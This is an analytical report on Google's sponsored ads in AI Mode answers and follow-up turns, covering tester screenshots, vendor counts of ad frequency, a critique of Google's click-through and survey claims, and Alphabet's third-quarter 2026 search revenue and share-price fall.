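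Direct Offers began as a pilot in January 2026 with brands such as Chewy, Gap and L'Oréal. The retailer sets up a deal, such as 20% off, and Google's software decides when to show it, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Mode Direct Offers Ads & Universal Commerce Protocol*. Briefly's *Google Introduces Agentic Commerce Protocol & Direct Offers Ads In AI Mode* notes that the offers first appeared only in a specific product view. In May, Google said the offers would move into the answer itself. It also promised bundles that Gemini would assemble from products the retailer allows, checkout within Google for some merchants, and travel deals from companies such as Booking and Expedia.

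A retailer that uses these offers gives Google some control over its prices as well as its ads. If the Delhi company made ₹4,000 on each purifier and offered a ₹2,000 discount, it would earn ₹2,000 on each extra sale but give up ₹2,000 whenever the buyer would have paid full price. Before advertising costs, the offer would pay off only if more than half of the discounted buyers would not have bought otherwise. The company has to rely on Google's software to pick out those buyers.

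## What testers saw under follow-up answers

Barry Schwartz, the executive editor of Search Engine Roundtable, saw ads under two AI Mode answers on Friday, November 6, 2026, nine days after Google announced multi-turn ads. He had asked which foldable phone to buy and then whether one of the phones needed a case. He published a screenshot and a short video the following Monday in *Google AI Mode Multiturn Ads* (2026), and Rijo later described the screenshot in detail.

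### The foldable phone conversation

AI Mode answered the first question with a list of five phones and a table comparing them. It then asked questions, including "Are you currently using an iPhone or an Android?" Google's standard disclaimer that AI can make mistakes and a row of feedback icons followed, and a sponsored unit came last. The unit had one "Sponsored" label, the heading "You might consider these related products:" and four product cards.

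The advertised phones only partly matched the recommended ones:

| Phone | Price in the answer | Price in the ads |
|---|---|---|
| Samsung Galaxy Z Fold 8 | $1,599.99 | $1,599.99 (256GB) and $2,199.99 (1TB) |
| Apple iPhone Duo | $1,999.00 | No ad |
| Google Pixel 11 Pro Fold | $1,649.00 | No ad |
| Samsung Galaxy Z Flip 8 | $33.34 a month for 36 months | No ad |
| Motorola Razr Fold | $1,899.99 | No ad |
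| Samsung Galaxy Z Fold 8 Ultra | Not on the list | $2,099.99 |
| Motorola Razr+ 2025 | Not on the list | $599.99 |

Of the five phones AI Mode recommended, only the Z Fold 8 had ads, which filled two of the four cards. The other two cards advertised phones that AI Mode had not recommended. One of them, the Razr+, cost about half as much as the cheapest recommended phone, the Z Flip 8, which comes to roughly $1,200 over three years.

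Schwartz then typed, "i love iphones, does the duo need a case?" AI Mode strongly recommended one. It listed Apple's $79 case and $129 folio with a kickstand, and named dbrand and Spigen as makers of rugged cases. A second sponsored unit appeared under this answer, with its own label and four new cards. One card advertised a $45.99 vegan leather case from Vyrloom, a brand the answer had not mentioned.

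In both turns, the ads fit the subject of the question better than the advice. This is consistent with Google's rules, which require an ad to be relevant to the answer but don't limit it to products the answer recommends. Which ads appear also depends on who bids, and Apple may not have bid. But a shopper could easily take "related products" at the end of a list of recommendations to mean more recommendations, and half of the phone cards here were for phones the answer hadn't recommended.

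### How many turns deep

Schwartz kept asking questions after the one about the case and saw "additional ads show up in the third and fourth follow-up queries." Taken literally, the fourth follow-up is the fifth question, because the opening question isn't a follow-up. The headline of Rijo's article uses this count, but the caption under the article's main picture says "the fourth question," which is one turn earlier.

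The caption is probably right. The question about the case was the first follow-up, so on a literal reading Schwartz reported ads on the first, third and fourth follow-ups but left out the second. If Schwartz meant the third and fourth queries, ads appeared on four turns in a row. Either way, ads appeared at least as late as the fourth turn. The screenshot shows only the first two turns, so the evidence for the later ads is a single sentence. Schwartz didn't report that the ads stopped, so four turns may not be the limit.

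### What a follow-up question adds

The most obvious effect of multi-turn ads is more ad space. If every answer has one unit of four cards, as in Schwartz's first two turns, a four-turn conversation contains 16 cards, compared with four if ads appear only under the first answer.

The new space can also suit different advertisers. Anyone curious about foldable phones might ask Schwartz's first question, and a company that sells iPhone cases would have had little reason to pay for that person's click. The second question came from someone who likes iPhones, is interested in a particular $1,999 model and is already thinking about accessories. Google's Vidhya Srinivasan made this argument in a February interview reported by PPC Land (2026), saying that a conversation gives Google "a lot more context into the user journey," including whether someone is looking for ideas, comparing products or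 ready to buy.

AI Mode prompts users for some of this information. For example, Schwartz's remark about loving iPhones answered its question about iPhone or Android. Schwartz (2026) reports in *Google AI Mode Follow-Up Questionnaire Style* that Google was testing a version later in November in which users pick from multiple-choice answers. Choosing an option takes less effort than typing, so this could lead to more follow-ups. It could also make preferences easier to match with products, though Google may simply want to give better answers.

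It is unclear how much of the conversation Google uses to choose an ad. According to The Keyword's *Google expands ad placements in AI Mode results*, Google told advertisers in 2025 documents that targeting would rely on the entire conversation. Schwartz's test is consistent with that but doesn't confirm it. The second question and its answer contained enough information to pick an iPhone Duo case, so Google could have ignored the first turn and shown the same ads. The distinction may not matter much in practice, because the model uses the earlier turns to write each answer, so even an ad matched only to the latest answer reflects what the user said before.

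Google hasn't published how often people ask follow-ups, so Jan-Willem Bobbink looked for evidence in Search Console, the Google tool that shows website owners which searches their pages appeared in. Google logs AI Mode follow-ups there as ordinary queries, but some, such as "what about salary," make sense only as part of a chat. GSC Wizard's *AI Mode Queries in Search Console* reports that across the 155 sites Bobbink studied, such questions grew 39-fold from June 2025 to September 2026, and replies such as "yes please" grew 21-fold.

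A 39-fold rise over that period is a little over 25% a month, slower than the 40% a month that Google reported for follow-ups in the United States. The two figures cover different periods and places, and Bobbink's method misses any follow-up that looks like a normal search, which might well include Schwartz's question about the case. Both sources show follow-ups growing quickly.

### Taylor's warning about timing

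According to PPC Land's February article, Dan Taylor, Google's vice president of global ads, said that people have longer back-and-forth conversations in AI Mode, so ads shown too early feel "intrusive" and create "a trust problem." The article quotes only these fragments, so it isn't clear what Taylor considered too early.

Multi-turn ads could solve this problem if Google left the first answer free of ads and waited until the user was clearly shopping to show them. But Schwartz also saw ads under the first answer, before naming a brand or a budget. At least for this question, Google has added later ad positions and kept the earliest one.

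Schwartz's conversation began too close to a purchase to show whether Google ever waits before showing ads, so it doesn't mean Google ignored Taylor's concern. Most people would expect ads next to a question like "Which foldable phone should I get?" The concern applies more to conversations that begin without any wish to buy something, like the earlier example of a dusty flat in Delhi. A useful test would start with a question of that sort, move gradually toward a purchase and record the turn on which the first ad appears.

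### One session, and a report that repeats it

Schwartz's test is good evidence that multi-turn ads exist, because Google had announced the format and the screenshot matches the company's description. Schwartz wrote only that the ads "seem live." On November 19 the aggregator PPC News Feed called them "fully operational in the U.S.," but it had no test of its own and, as Rijo points out, was repeating Schwartz's report.

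The test can't show how common the ads are. It was apparently one session, on a desktop computer, about a product that many companies advertise, and testers are more likely to publish a screenshot with ads than one without. A "Sign in" button in the screenshot indicates that Schwartz was not signed in to a Google account. Google therefore couldn't have used connected Gmail or Photos data to choose these ads, and a signed-in user might have seen different ones.

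Other screenshots show how AI Mode ads have changed, though mostly within single answers. Brodie Clark, a search consultant, posted one of the first in November 2025. It showed ads at the bottom of the response. A Google spokesperson replied that such ads were part of tests that had been running for several months, according to Engadget's *Google is testing ads in AI Mode*.

By August 31, 2026, Clark was also seeing ads in the middle of answers. PPC Land's *Google tests two shopping ad placements inside AI Mode results* (2026) describes an answer about bed sheets with five sponsored products between the opening explanation and AI Mode's questions to the user. In a second answer, about headphones, one sponsored product came with four bullet points written by the model, and a separate block of four ads appeared at the bottom.

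In early November, Sachin Patel posted a screenshot of four ads for a single query. Schwartz (2026) wrote in *Google AI Mode With Four Ads* that one or two ads had been usual, and sometimes three, but wasn't sure that four was new. The bed sheet example had already contained five product cards.

On November 12 Glenn Gabe, another search consultant, posted an AI Mode answer about golf shoes that had four sponsored cards directly beneath its questions about size and fit. Rijo (2026), in *Google AI Mode gains local retailer ads after Search growth slows*, quotes the heading as "here are some options available from local retailers." Only two of the four cards showed a location. Clicking a source in the answer opened a product panel with more paid listings, and a second analyst counted four separate ad placements in the response.

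These sightings make Schwartz's result more believable because they show Google adding ads to AI Mode in several ways at once. But Gabe's and Patel's screenshots are evidence of how many ads one answer can hold, and provide little evidence of how often ads return on later turns.

### Counting the ads

To find out how common an ad is, a researcher has to choose a set of searches in advance, run them all and count how many results show ads. Adthena did this for AI Overviews in November 2025 and found 13 ads in 25,000 results pages. PPC Land's *Adthena's 29M query report reveals what's actually working in AI search ads* (2026) says the rate has "grown substantially" since then.

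The method is still a useful model, partly because its limits are easy to see. With only 13 sightings, the true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from about one page in 3,600 to one in 1,100, assuming the pages were a random sample. Many results pages have no AI Overview, but Adthena divided by all the pages it monitored, so the rate among pages that did have one must have been higher.

SE Ranking, which sells search-tracking software, did the largest count for AI Mode and found far more ads. It searched 50,032 commercial keywords in the United States on June 30, 2026. Search Engine Land's *Google AI Mode ads reach nearly 30% of queries* reports that 14,733 of them, or 29.45%, brought up text ads. Two ads appeared in 71.1% of those cases and one in the rest, an average of about half an ad per keyword searched.

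Ads appeared more often on keywords with expensive clicks, showing on 54% of those costing $10 or more a click and 24% of those costing less than $2. The rate was 72% for pets and under 3% for healthcare. Even that low healthcare rate is notable because Google bars healthcare ads inside AI Overviews. According to PPC Land's article on Clark's bed sheet and headphone screenshots, Google confirmed in June that it was testing healthcare ads in AI Mode in the United States, so the ban evidently isn't absolute there.

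SE Ranking also found that AI Mode cited only 11.5% of advertisers' websites for the same keyword. Citing a website is different from recommending a product, but this result, like Schwartz's test, suggests that the companies in the ads are mostly not the ones that appear in the answer.

Search Engine Journal's *Google AI Mode Ads Rarely Match The Sources It Cites* notes that SE Ranking chose its keywords to trigger text ads, so the 29% figure doesn't measure how often ads appear across all AI Mode queries, many of which have nothing to do with buying. SE Ranking also undercounted ads by leaving out product carousels, and would not have counted Schwartz's phone and case units as ads. SE Ranking noted that AI Mode's results vary between sessions, so a single check can miss ads that appear at other times.

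Similarweb, which measures web traffic, reported in August that nearly 30% of "ad-eligible" AI Mode queries had ads, according to PPC Land's *Similarweb opens AI ad data* (2026). The match with SE Ranking's result is only weak confirmation, because each result depends on which queries the company treats as eligible. PPC Land warns that measurements from competing vendors diverge sharply. *Ads In Google AI Answers Concentrate In Apparel & Electronics* (Southern, 2026) covers a more recent count, which compared five shopping categories before the holidays. Schwartz's subject, phones, falls under electronics, where ads are relatively likely.

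Advertisers can't get the missing data from their own accounts because Google doesn't report results by turn. Kerhoas (2026), in *AI search activity is nearly invisible in Google Ads search terms reports*, analyzed more than 400 accounts and found no clear shift toward longer queries, even though AI Mode queries are longer.

SE Ranking counted keywords four months before multi-turn ads launched, so its count can't show how often ads appear under follow-up answers. There appears to be no published count that does. Making one would be harder than repeating Adthena's exercise, because a researcher can't write all the questions in advance. "Does the duo need a case?" makes sense only if AI Mode has just mentioned the iPhone Duo, which it might not do in another session. The researcher or a second AI model would have to write follow-ups during the conversation, and repeatedly steering it toward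 purchases would overstate how often ads appear.

Such a count would also need two rates: the share of answers with ads and the share of conversations with at least one ad. In an invented example, a researcher runs 1,000 conversations of four turns each and finds ads on 300 first answers, 200 second answers, 150 third answers and 100 fourth answers. Ads then appear on 19% of all answers. The share of conversations with at least one ad could be as low as 30%, if the later ads all fall in conversations that began with one, or as high as 75%, if no conversation has ads twice. At the low end, Google would be showing more ads to people who had already seen them, while at the high end it would be reaching people who saw none under the first answer.

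## Google's claims about clicks and engagement

Google has not released click-through rates for ads in AI Mode. Outsiders can count the ads, but only Google can see how often people click them across the whole product. It has made general statements about how users respond, most of them on October 28, 2026, when Thakur published the post about the expansion and Schindler spoke to investors.

| Date | Speaker | Claim | Figures published |
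|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Srinivasan | "People have been finding the ads within AI Overviews helpful" | None |
| May 20, 2026 | Google, announcing new ad formats | "75% of people report making faster, more confident decisions using AI Mode" | Percentage, sample size, countries |
| October 28, 2026 | Thakur | Sponsored and organic "product list items within AI Mode" have "already similar" click-through rates | None |
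| October 28, 2026 | Thakur | People are "comfortable with ads in AI Mode and find them highly relevant" | None |
| October 28, 2026 | Schindler (paraphrased) | Sponsored product listings in AI Mode get click-through rates comparable to organic ones, and users find the ads relevant | None |

### Sponsored and organic product listings

Thakur's claim about clicks, which Rijo quotes in full, compares sponsored product listings in AI Mode with organic ones, which advertisers don't pay for. Schindler made the same comparison on the earnings call, according to Abu-Fadel, who relays a TechCrunch report that gave no figures.

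Neither statement, as reported, compares ads in AI Mode with anything on the ordinary results page. Abu-Fadel's article mentions multi-turn ads only as something Google was expanding in the United States, and it contains no claim from Schindler that they are as engaging as regular search results. Sood's description of the click-through rates as "comparable to regular product results" could be misread as a comparison with ordinary search, because it leaves out Thakur's words "within AI Mode."

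Thakur's claim is also weak evidence about multi-turn ads, because Google launched them the same day. The clicks behind the "already similar" rates probably came mostly from ads under first answers. They must also have come almost entirely from the United States, the only country where Google had said it was showing these ads.

Google didn't publish the click rates for ads and organic items, the number of users or the period it measured. It didn't define "similar" either, so rates of 1.0% and 1.3% might qualify, though the second is 30% higher. It's also unclear what Google counts as a click. An ad normally leads to the seller's website, while an organic item may open a panel inside AI Mode, as a source did in Gabe's golf shoe example. If Google counts opening a panel as a click, the two rates measure different actions.

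Thakur's claim covers only product listings, not the text ads that SE Ranking counted. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Expands Ads In AI Mode In More Countries*, was unsure how much weight to give it because product results are so graphical, and asked, "what about the text links?" Google hasn't answered that question.

Still, the claim is probably true under some reasonable definition, because Schindler repeated it to investors and Alphabet can get into legal trouble for misleading them. It could even be impressive. In Schwartz's foldable phone test, the sponsored unit came at the end of the answer, where matching the click-through rate of products listed higher up would be a good result.

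The two click-through rates could also be similar because some users don't notice which products are sponsored and treat all the cards as recommendations. Click data alone can't distinguish users who welcome the ads from users who miss the label.

### Google's user research

Thakur cites "our research" for the claim that people are comfortable with the ads, but doesn't say how many people took part, what Google asked them or which ads they had seen. The post then cites the click-through rates as support, introducing them with "In fact." But someone can click an ad and still prefer answers without ads, or be comfortable with ads because they rarely see any.

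Google made a similar claim about AI Overviews 17 months earlier. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads Come To AI Mode & AI Overviews Desktop* quotes Srinivasan as saying people found the ads helpful because they could quickly connect with relevant businesses. Srinivasan gave no figures, and the same article says the ads were extremely rare at the time. In December 2025, PPC Land noted that Google had still not disclosed how often it showed ads in AI Overviews or how often people clicked them. It also noted that Google's public statements emphasized user satisfaction over results for advertisers.

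The 75% figure is much better documented. In a footnote to its May 2026 announcement, Google says it commissioned the polling company Ipsos to run an online survey in December 2025. The 13,189 respondents were adults in 25 countries who, in the past week, had bought something that required some thought. All of them already used AI Overviews, AI Mode or both for shopping.

This makes "75% of people" misleading. People who had tried AI Mode for shopping and given up on it would not have qualified for the survey unless they used AI Overviews instead. Some respondents may have used only AI Overviews, although Google applies the result to AI Mode. Google may have asked only AI Mode users this question, but then the 75% figure would be based on fewer than 13,189 people.

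A random sample of 13,189 people would have a margin of error of less than one percentage point. But Google did not weight the results by population, so a respondent in Singapore may count as much as one in India, which has more than 200 times as many people. The footnote also omits the wording of the question. "Faster, more confident decisions" combines two claims, and respondents judged their own speed, without a measurement of how long ordinary search would have taken them.

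The survey result is about AI Mode, not the ads in it. In December 2025, Google was still testing ads in AI Mode only in the United States, so respondents in the other 24 countries could have found AI Mode very useful without ever seeing an ad there. Google uses the figure to introduce new ad formats, but the survey provides no evidence that ads help people decide.

### Click-through rates and revenue

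Thakur's claim would still be true if people clicked both sponsored and organic products in AI Mode much less often than products on the ordinary results page, perhaps because the answer already tells them what they need. Google could earn less from ads in AI Mode than from ads in ordinary search even if their click-through rates were the same, because revenue per query also depends on the number of ads and the price of a click.

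The numbers in this example are invented, and each column covers 1,000 queries about products:

| | Ordinary search | AI Mode, low click-through rate | AI Mode, same rate as ordinary search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click-through rate, organic products | 3% | 1% | 3% |
| Click-through rate, sponsored products | 3% | 1% | 3% |
| Sponsored products shown | 2,000 | 500 | 500 |
| Clicks on sponsored products | 60 | 5 | 15 |
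| Price per click | $1.00 | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| Revenue | $60 | $5 | $15 |

Sponsored and organic products have the same click-through rate in all three columns, but revenue ranges from $5 to $60. In the last column, AI Mode has the same click-through rate as ordinary search but earns a quarter as much because it shows a quarter as many ads. But if better matching led advertisers to pay $5.00 a click in AI Mode, those 15 clicks would bring in $75, more than ordinary search.

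Google's explanation of its results shows that revenue can be lower even when click-through rates are similar. *Google Says Lower AI Mode Monetization Weighed On Search Growth* (Southern, 2026) reports that, on the day Thakur published the claim, the company gave lower monetization in AI Mode as one reason search revenue grew more slowly.

### How selection affects the comparison

Google's help page says ads can appear when "a search or conversation has commercial relevance." This fits with SE Ranking's finding that ads were more common on keywords with expensive clicks. Organic products can appear in a wider range of answers, including answers to people who are only curious. If Google compared all sponsored listings with all organic listings, the sponsored ones had an advantage because Google showed them to people who were more likely to click on any product.

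In a hypothetical set of 1,000 follow-up questions, each answer shows one organic product. In 200 of them the user is ready to buy, and 8% of those users click the product, for 16 clicks. In the other 800 the user is browsing, and 0.5% click, for 4 clicks. The overall organic click-through rate is 2% (20 clicks on 1,000 products).

Suppose Google shows an ad only to the 200 users who are ready to buy, and 4 of them click it. The ad's click-through rate is 2%, the same as the organic product's overall rate, so Google could accurately say the rates are similar. But in the answers that contain both, people click the organic product four times as often as the ad.

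Google may have avoided this problem by comparing only answers that contain both kinds of listing, but Thakur's phrase "within AI Mode" doesn't make clear whether it did. A fair comparison would also need to account for position, since people are less likely to see an ad at the bottom of an answer.

The auction also selects for ads that people are likely to click, so the click-through rate of the winning ads partly reflects which ads Google chose not to show.

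This kind of selection is good practice because most users would rather see ads when they are shopping than when they are asking about a medical symptom or the history of Rome. But it makes a high click-through rate a poor predictor of what will happen as Google shows more ads. If Google started with the most commercial follow-ups and moved on to less commercial ones, the average rate would probably fall, even if the original ads did as well as before. Google could still earn more revenue overall from the additional ads.

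### Why longer queries might improve matching

Google has a reasonable argument for expecting ads to do well in AI Mode. Thakur notes that queries there are longer and writes that "AI helps us better understand what people are looking for." Someone who types "laptop" could be a student with little money, a gamer or an office manager buying 50 machines, and Google has to guess which ad to show. If the person instead asks for a light laptop for college with a long battery life, Google can rule out most of the unsuitable ads.

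Follow-up questions can further narrow the choice of ads. In Sood's example, a user searches for a laptop and then asks AI Mode to show only models under $1,000. Google can then leave out an ad for a $2,500 laptop that might have seemed relevant before the follow-up. The user wastes less time, and the advertiser pays for fewer pointless clicks. Google also benefits if people click more or advertisers bid more.

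But extra words don't always help. The long question about a dusty flat in Delhi is less clear about what the person wants to buy than "air purifier for bedroom". A very specific request may also leave few suitable advertisers, and the price of a click can fall when fewer of them bid. In Schwartz's test, the narrower question about an iPhone Duo case brought up ads for cases, but one conversation can't show whether people click such ads more often.

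Google could test the argument by publishing click-through rates for short and long queries about the same type of product, with the ads in the same position. But people who write long queries may click more because they are more serious about buying. A better experiment would use only long queries, with Google's software choosing ads based on the full text for half of them and on a short summary for the rest.

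### What a holdout test would add

In a holdout test, Google would withhold ads from a random group of users and compare them with users who see ads as normal. To test multi-turn ads, it would show both groups ads under the first answer but give only one group ads under follow-ups. With random assignment, each group would contain about the same share of serious shoppers, so differences too large to be chance would be due to the ads.

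Google could also run the ad auction for the holdout group without displaying the winning ad. Researchers could then compare the follow-ups where an ad would have appeared with those where one did.

Such a test could show whether ad clicks are additional or replace clicks on organic results. Suppose that, per 1,000 conversations, users shown multi-turn ads click on those ads 20 times and on organic links 60 times, while the holdout group clicks on organic links 75 times. The ads have added only 5 clicks, and the other 15 replaced clicks on organic links. Google is paid for all 20, but a retailer that would have received some of those 15 visits for free now either pays for them or loses them to another advertiser.

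A holdout test would also measure engagement more usefully than ad clicks do. Google could see whether people shown multi-turn ads ask fewer follow-ups, abandon more conversations or return to AI Mode less often. It would need to run the test for months, since people might tolerate the ads for a week and then gradually stop using AI Mode. If Google gave both groups the same survey, it could also learn whether the ads make people less satisfied with AI Mode.

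Growth in total use is not enough to answer these questions. According to Abu-Fadel, Pichai told investors in October that search queries were growing at their fastest annual rate in five years. Ads in AI Mode are therefore unlikely to have driven away many people, but the figure covers all of Google Search, and multi-turn ads had only just launched. Queries might have grown faster without the ads, or at the same rate.

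Revenue would be harder to measure this way, because both groups share the same advertisers. If an advertiser with a daily budget of $100 can't spend it on the holdout group, some of the money may go to ads for the other group. The ads would then appear to bring in more extra revenue than they do. Google could reduce this problem by splitting each advertiser's budget between the two groups in proportion to their size.

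Google has enough users that it could run a holdout test by withholding ads from only a small share of them, and lose little revenue. It may already have run one. When ads launched in AI Overviews in October 2024, Thakur said the company had "carefully tested the integration of ads," according to PPC Land. The October 2026 post doesn't mention a holdout test of ads in AI Mode.

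## What Alphabet's accounts show about AI Mode

Alphabet does not publish AI Mode's revenue. It counts ads there under Search & other, which covers advertising revenue from Google Search and several smaller Google products, such as Gmail and Google Maps. Search & other brought in $63.35 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 12% more than a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). It had grown 19% in the first quarter and 17% in the second. Forrester's *Google Search Queries Hit a Five-Year High, and Search Revenue Didn’t Follow* (2026) puts the third-quarter figure roughly $1.6 billion below what analysts expected.

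Pichai told investors that search queries were growing at their fastest annual rate in five years but didn't give the rate, according to *Alphabet shares fall 12.6% as AI Mode monetization trails traditional search* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). Without it, nobody outside Google can tell whether the average search earned more or less than a year earlier. Either 9% or 15% could be a five-year high. With revenue up 12%, revenue per query would have risen about 3% if queries grew 9%, but fallen about 3% if they grew 15% (1.12 ÷ 1.15 ≈ 0.97).

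What Google counts as a query is also unclear. In its May report on AI Mode, Google counted each follow-up as a separate query. Someone who used to type one search and read three web pages may now ask four questions. If Google counts follow-ups the same way across all of Search, this change would increase queries even if people were looking things up no more often than before.

### The causes Google named

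The best evidence that AI Mode earns less than ordinary search is what Schindler said on the October 28 earnings call. Strong growth in AI Mode queries, Schindler said, "had an impact because of the lower monetization we were seeing in AI Mode." This is believable because Google has every reason to present AI Mode favorably to investors. But Schindler did not say how much less AI Mode earned, and gave three other reasons why growth had slowed since the second quarter:

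- Changes in exchange rates were the largest single cause.
- Some retailers in Asia and the Pacific cut their advertising after the European Union ended an exemption for low-value imports.
- Media and entertainment companies returned to normal spending after the World Cup had raised it in the second quarter.

Anat Ashkenazi, Alphabet's chief financial officer, added that the comparison had become harder. Search growth had picked up in the third quarter of 2025, so the same quarter of 2026 was measured against a higher figure. If a business's revenue rises from $100 to $120 and then to $140, it grows by $20 each time, but its growth rate falls from 20% to 17%.

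Forrester estimates that currency accounts for one or two of the five points by which Search growth slowed. Alphabet doesn't publish Search growth without exchange-rate changes, so Forrester used company-wide figures. Total revenue grew 24% in the second quarter, or 23% without exchange-rate changes, and 25% in the third quarter with or without them. Currency therefore went from adding about one point of growth to adding roughly nothing. Ashkenazi called it a slight headwind.

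If that is right, AI Mode's contribution to the slowdown was at most roughly $1.1 billion. Schindler ranked currency first, so AI Mode can't have cost more than currency did, which is at most two points of growth. Each point is worth about $570 million, because Search & other brought in about $56.6 billion in the third quarter of 2025. The ceiling would be higher if Search is more exposed to exchange rates than the rest of Alphabet. It also covers only the slowdown since the second quarter, so it excludes any revenue Google was already missing in the spring if AI Mode was earning less than ordinary search then.

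### Clicks and prices

Alphabet's quarterly filing with US regulators breaks the growth down further. Paid clicks rose 8% from a year earlier and cost per click rose 4%. Multiplying the two gives the growth in revenue:

**1.08 × 1.04 ≈ 1.12**

Rijo reports that in the first nine months of 2026, paid clicks rose 11% and cost per click again rose 4%. That period includes the weaker third quarter, so clicks must have grown by roughly 12% or 13% in the first half of the year. Most of the slowdown therefore came from clicks, since cost per click kept rising at about the same rate.

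Lower monetization in AI Mode could produce this pattern, if people there see fewer ads or click on them less often. Currency is a worse explanation for the slowdown in clicks, because a stronger dollar makes a click in Europe worth fewer dollars but doesn't change how many Europeans click. Schindler's ranking could still be correct, because the published rates are rounded to whole percentages and something else may have pushed prices up while currency pulled them down.

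The Asian retailers and the end of the World Cup are more likely causes. When advertisers cut their budgets, Google has fewer ads to show, and people click on fewer ads. Alphabet doesn't break down paid clicks by product or type of advertiser, so its figures don't distinguish the effects of these causes from the effect of AI Mode.

### How queries can grow faster than revenue

Usage can grow faster than revenue. Suppose people make 100 ordinary searches, each earning Google 1 unit of revenue, and then make 20 additional queries in AI Mode, each earning 0.4. Queries have risen 20%, to 120, but revenue has risen only 8%, to 108. Average revenue per query has fallen from 1 to 0.9, even though ordinary search earns the same as before.

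The 8 extra units shrink, and can become a loss, if some AI Mode queries replace ordinary searches:

| | Before AI Mode | All AI Mode queries are extra | A third replace ordinary searches | Half replace ordinary searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary searches, earning 1 each | 100 | 100 | 90 | 80 |
| AI Mode queries, earning 0.4 each | 0 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| Total queries | 100 | 120 | 120 | 120 |
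| Revenue | 100 | 108 | 102 | 96 |
| Revenue per query | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

Total queries rise 20% in each of the last three columns, but revenue ranges from 8% higher to 4% lower. If an AI Mode query earns 0.4 times as much as an ordinary search, AI Mode adds to revenue as long as fewer than 40% of its queries replace ordinary searches. If Google raised that ratio to 0.7, the threshold would rise to 70%.

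Schindler's remark suggests that some AI Mode queries replace other searches. If every AI Mode query were extra, rapid growth in AI Mode would have raised revenue growth, however little each query earned. But Schindler may have meant only that revenue grew less than such a large increase in queries would normally have produced. That could be true even if AI Mode replaced no searches, as in the second column.

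### The earlier statement about AI Overviews

A year earlier, Google had been more reassuring to investors about AI Overviews, its other AI answers. On Alphabet's *2025 Q3 Earnings Call* (2025), Schindler said they earned money at about the same rate as ordinary search.

Both statements can be true, because Google can still sell its usual ads around an AI Overview, but in the third quarter of 2026 it apparently showed ads in AI Mode only in the United States.

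The difference matters more as Google makes it easier to move from an AI Overview into AI Mode. That might bring Google more queries but, at least for now, less revenue from some of the people who switch.

### Whether the gap will close

Tom Davenport, a Babson College professor who studies AI, expects Google's revenue problem to be temporary. He says in Marketplace's *Here's why Alphabet stock plummeted today* (2026) that the company has "always been pretty good about figuring out how to monetize these capabilities." Google is acting on the same view by expanding ads in AI Mode to more countries and adding them to follow-up answers.

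The limited reach of the ads is a good reason to expect the gap to narrow. Suppose a quarter of AI Mode queries come from the United States and earn 0.8 each, compared with 1 for an ordinary search, while the rest come from countries without ads in AI Mode and earn nothing. The worldwide average is then 0.2, and Google could raise it considerably just by showing ads in the other countries. Schindler didn't say whether the lower monetization referred to the United States, the whole world or both, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from places where Google wasn't yet selling ads.

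Forrester is more pessimistic, arguing that exchange rates, the World Cup and the change in European import rules will stop affecting growth, but AI Mode's effect will get larger each quarter as more people use it, "until ad yield inside the answer catches up." Forrester runs a company that measures visibility in AI answers and says this is not a neutral position.

Conversations may produce fewer paid clicks no matter how many ads Google adds, because someone who gets a full answer has less reason to visit an advertiser's website. Chirag Shah, a professor at the University of Washington, told Marketplace that people who rely on AI Overviews aren't clicking on ads, and that Google is "cannibalizing its own product" because a competitor would do it otherwise. Shah gave no data in the piece, and the claim about AI Overviews is hard to reconcile with Schindler's statement that they earn about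 as much as ordinary search. Shah also calls this a transition period, which does not amount to predicting a permanent loss.

Long conversations can also reduce revenue per query without reducing Google's total revenue. A shopper might make two ordinary searches for an air purifier and click one ad that earns Google $1.00, or 50 cents per query. The same shopper might instead ask AI Mode five questions and click one ad that earns the same $1.00, or 20 cents per query. Showing ads on every turn would not necessarily close this gap, because the shopper still wants only one air purifier. Revenue per shopper would be a better measure, but Google doesn't publish it.

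Even if AI Mode queries always earn less than ordinary searches, they hold down revenue growth only while their share of queries is rising. In the first example, that share went from zero to one in six. If it then stays there and both kinds of query grow 10% the next year, 110 ordinary searches and 22 AI Mode queries together earn 118.8. That is 10% more than the previous year's 108, so revenue again grows as fast as queries, although Google still earns less per query than it used to. Forrester's argument that the effect gets larger each quarter therefore depends on AI Mode continuing to gain share quickly, as well as on its queries continuing to earn less.

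The United States is the best place to test this, because Google has sold ads in AI Mode there the longest. If AI Mode's revenue per query has risen steadily there, any slowdown it caused in Search growth is much more likely to be temporary, but Alphabet hasn't released that figure. Total Search revenue is a poor substitute, because growth could recover in the next few quarters as the other causes of the slowdown fade, even if AI Mode's revenue per query doesn't improve.

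### The fall in Alphabet's share price

On October 29, the day after the results, Alphabet's Class A shares fell 12.6%, their worst day since they began trading more than 20 years ago, according to Fortune's *Alphabet’s stock has worst day in over 20 years* (2026), an Associated Press report. They closed at $283.82. *Is AI Mode doomed?* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company lost about $482 billion in market value.

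Investors had several disappointments to react to at once:

| Measure, third quarter of 2026 | Result | Analysts' expectation |
|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | $127.58 billion | $127.97 billion |
| Search & other revenue | $63.35 billion | About $65 billion |
| Earnings per share | $2.12 | About $3.01 |
| Free cash flow | −$9.1 billion | About −$2.7 billion |

The largest part of Alphabet's earnings miss came from its equity investments, not from search. Huamani (2026) reports in *Google misses Wall Street expectations, Alphabet stock sinks in early after-hours trading* that an $8.7 billion loss on those investments took 55 cents off earnings per share. Without it, Alphabet would have earned $2.67 a share, still 34 cents short of expectations. Its operating income, which excludes those investments, rose 30%.

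Free cash flow is the cash a company's operations bring in minus what it spends on property and equipment. Alphabet's operations brought in $42.3 billion, and it spent $51.4 billion, mostly on data centers, servers and chips for AI. That was more than double its spending a year earlier. Free cash flow was negative for the second quarter in a row, and Alphabet raised $28.7 billion by borrowing and $12.4 billion by selling new shares, according to *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026). Ashkenazi told investors to expect spending to "increase significantly" in 2027.

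News coverage differed on which of these mattered most. The Associated Press report in Fortune mentions weaker growth than analysts expected and concern about whether Alphabet's AI investments will pay off. In *Google parent Alphabet suffers nearly $500B Wall Street wipeout*, Miller (2026) emphasizes AI spending. In *Shares in Google owner Alphabet plummet on profit miss, ad slowdown*, Kitson (2026) puts the lower profit and slower advertising growth first. Marketplace attributes the fall to the earnings report as a whole and mentions weak ad sales first.

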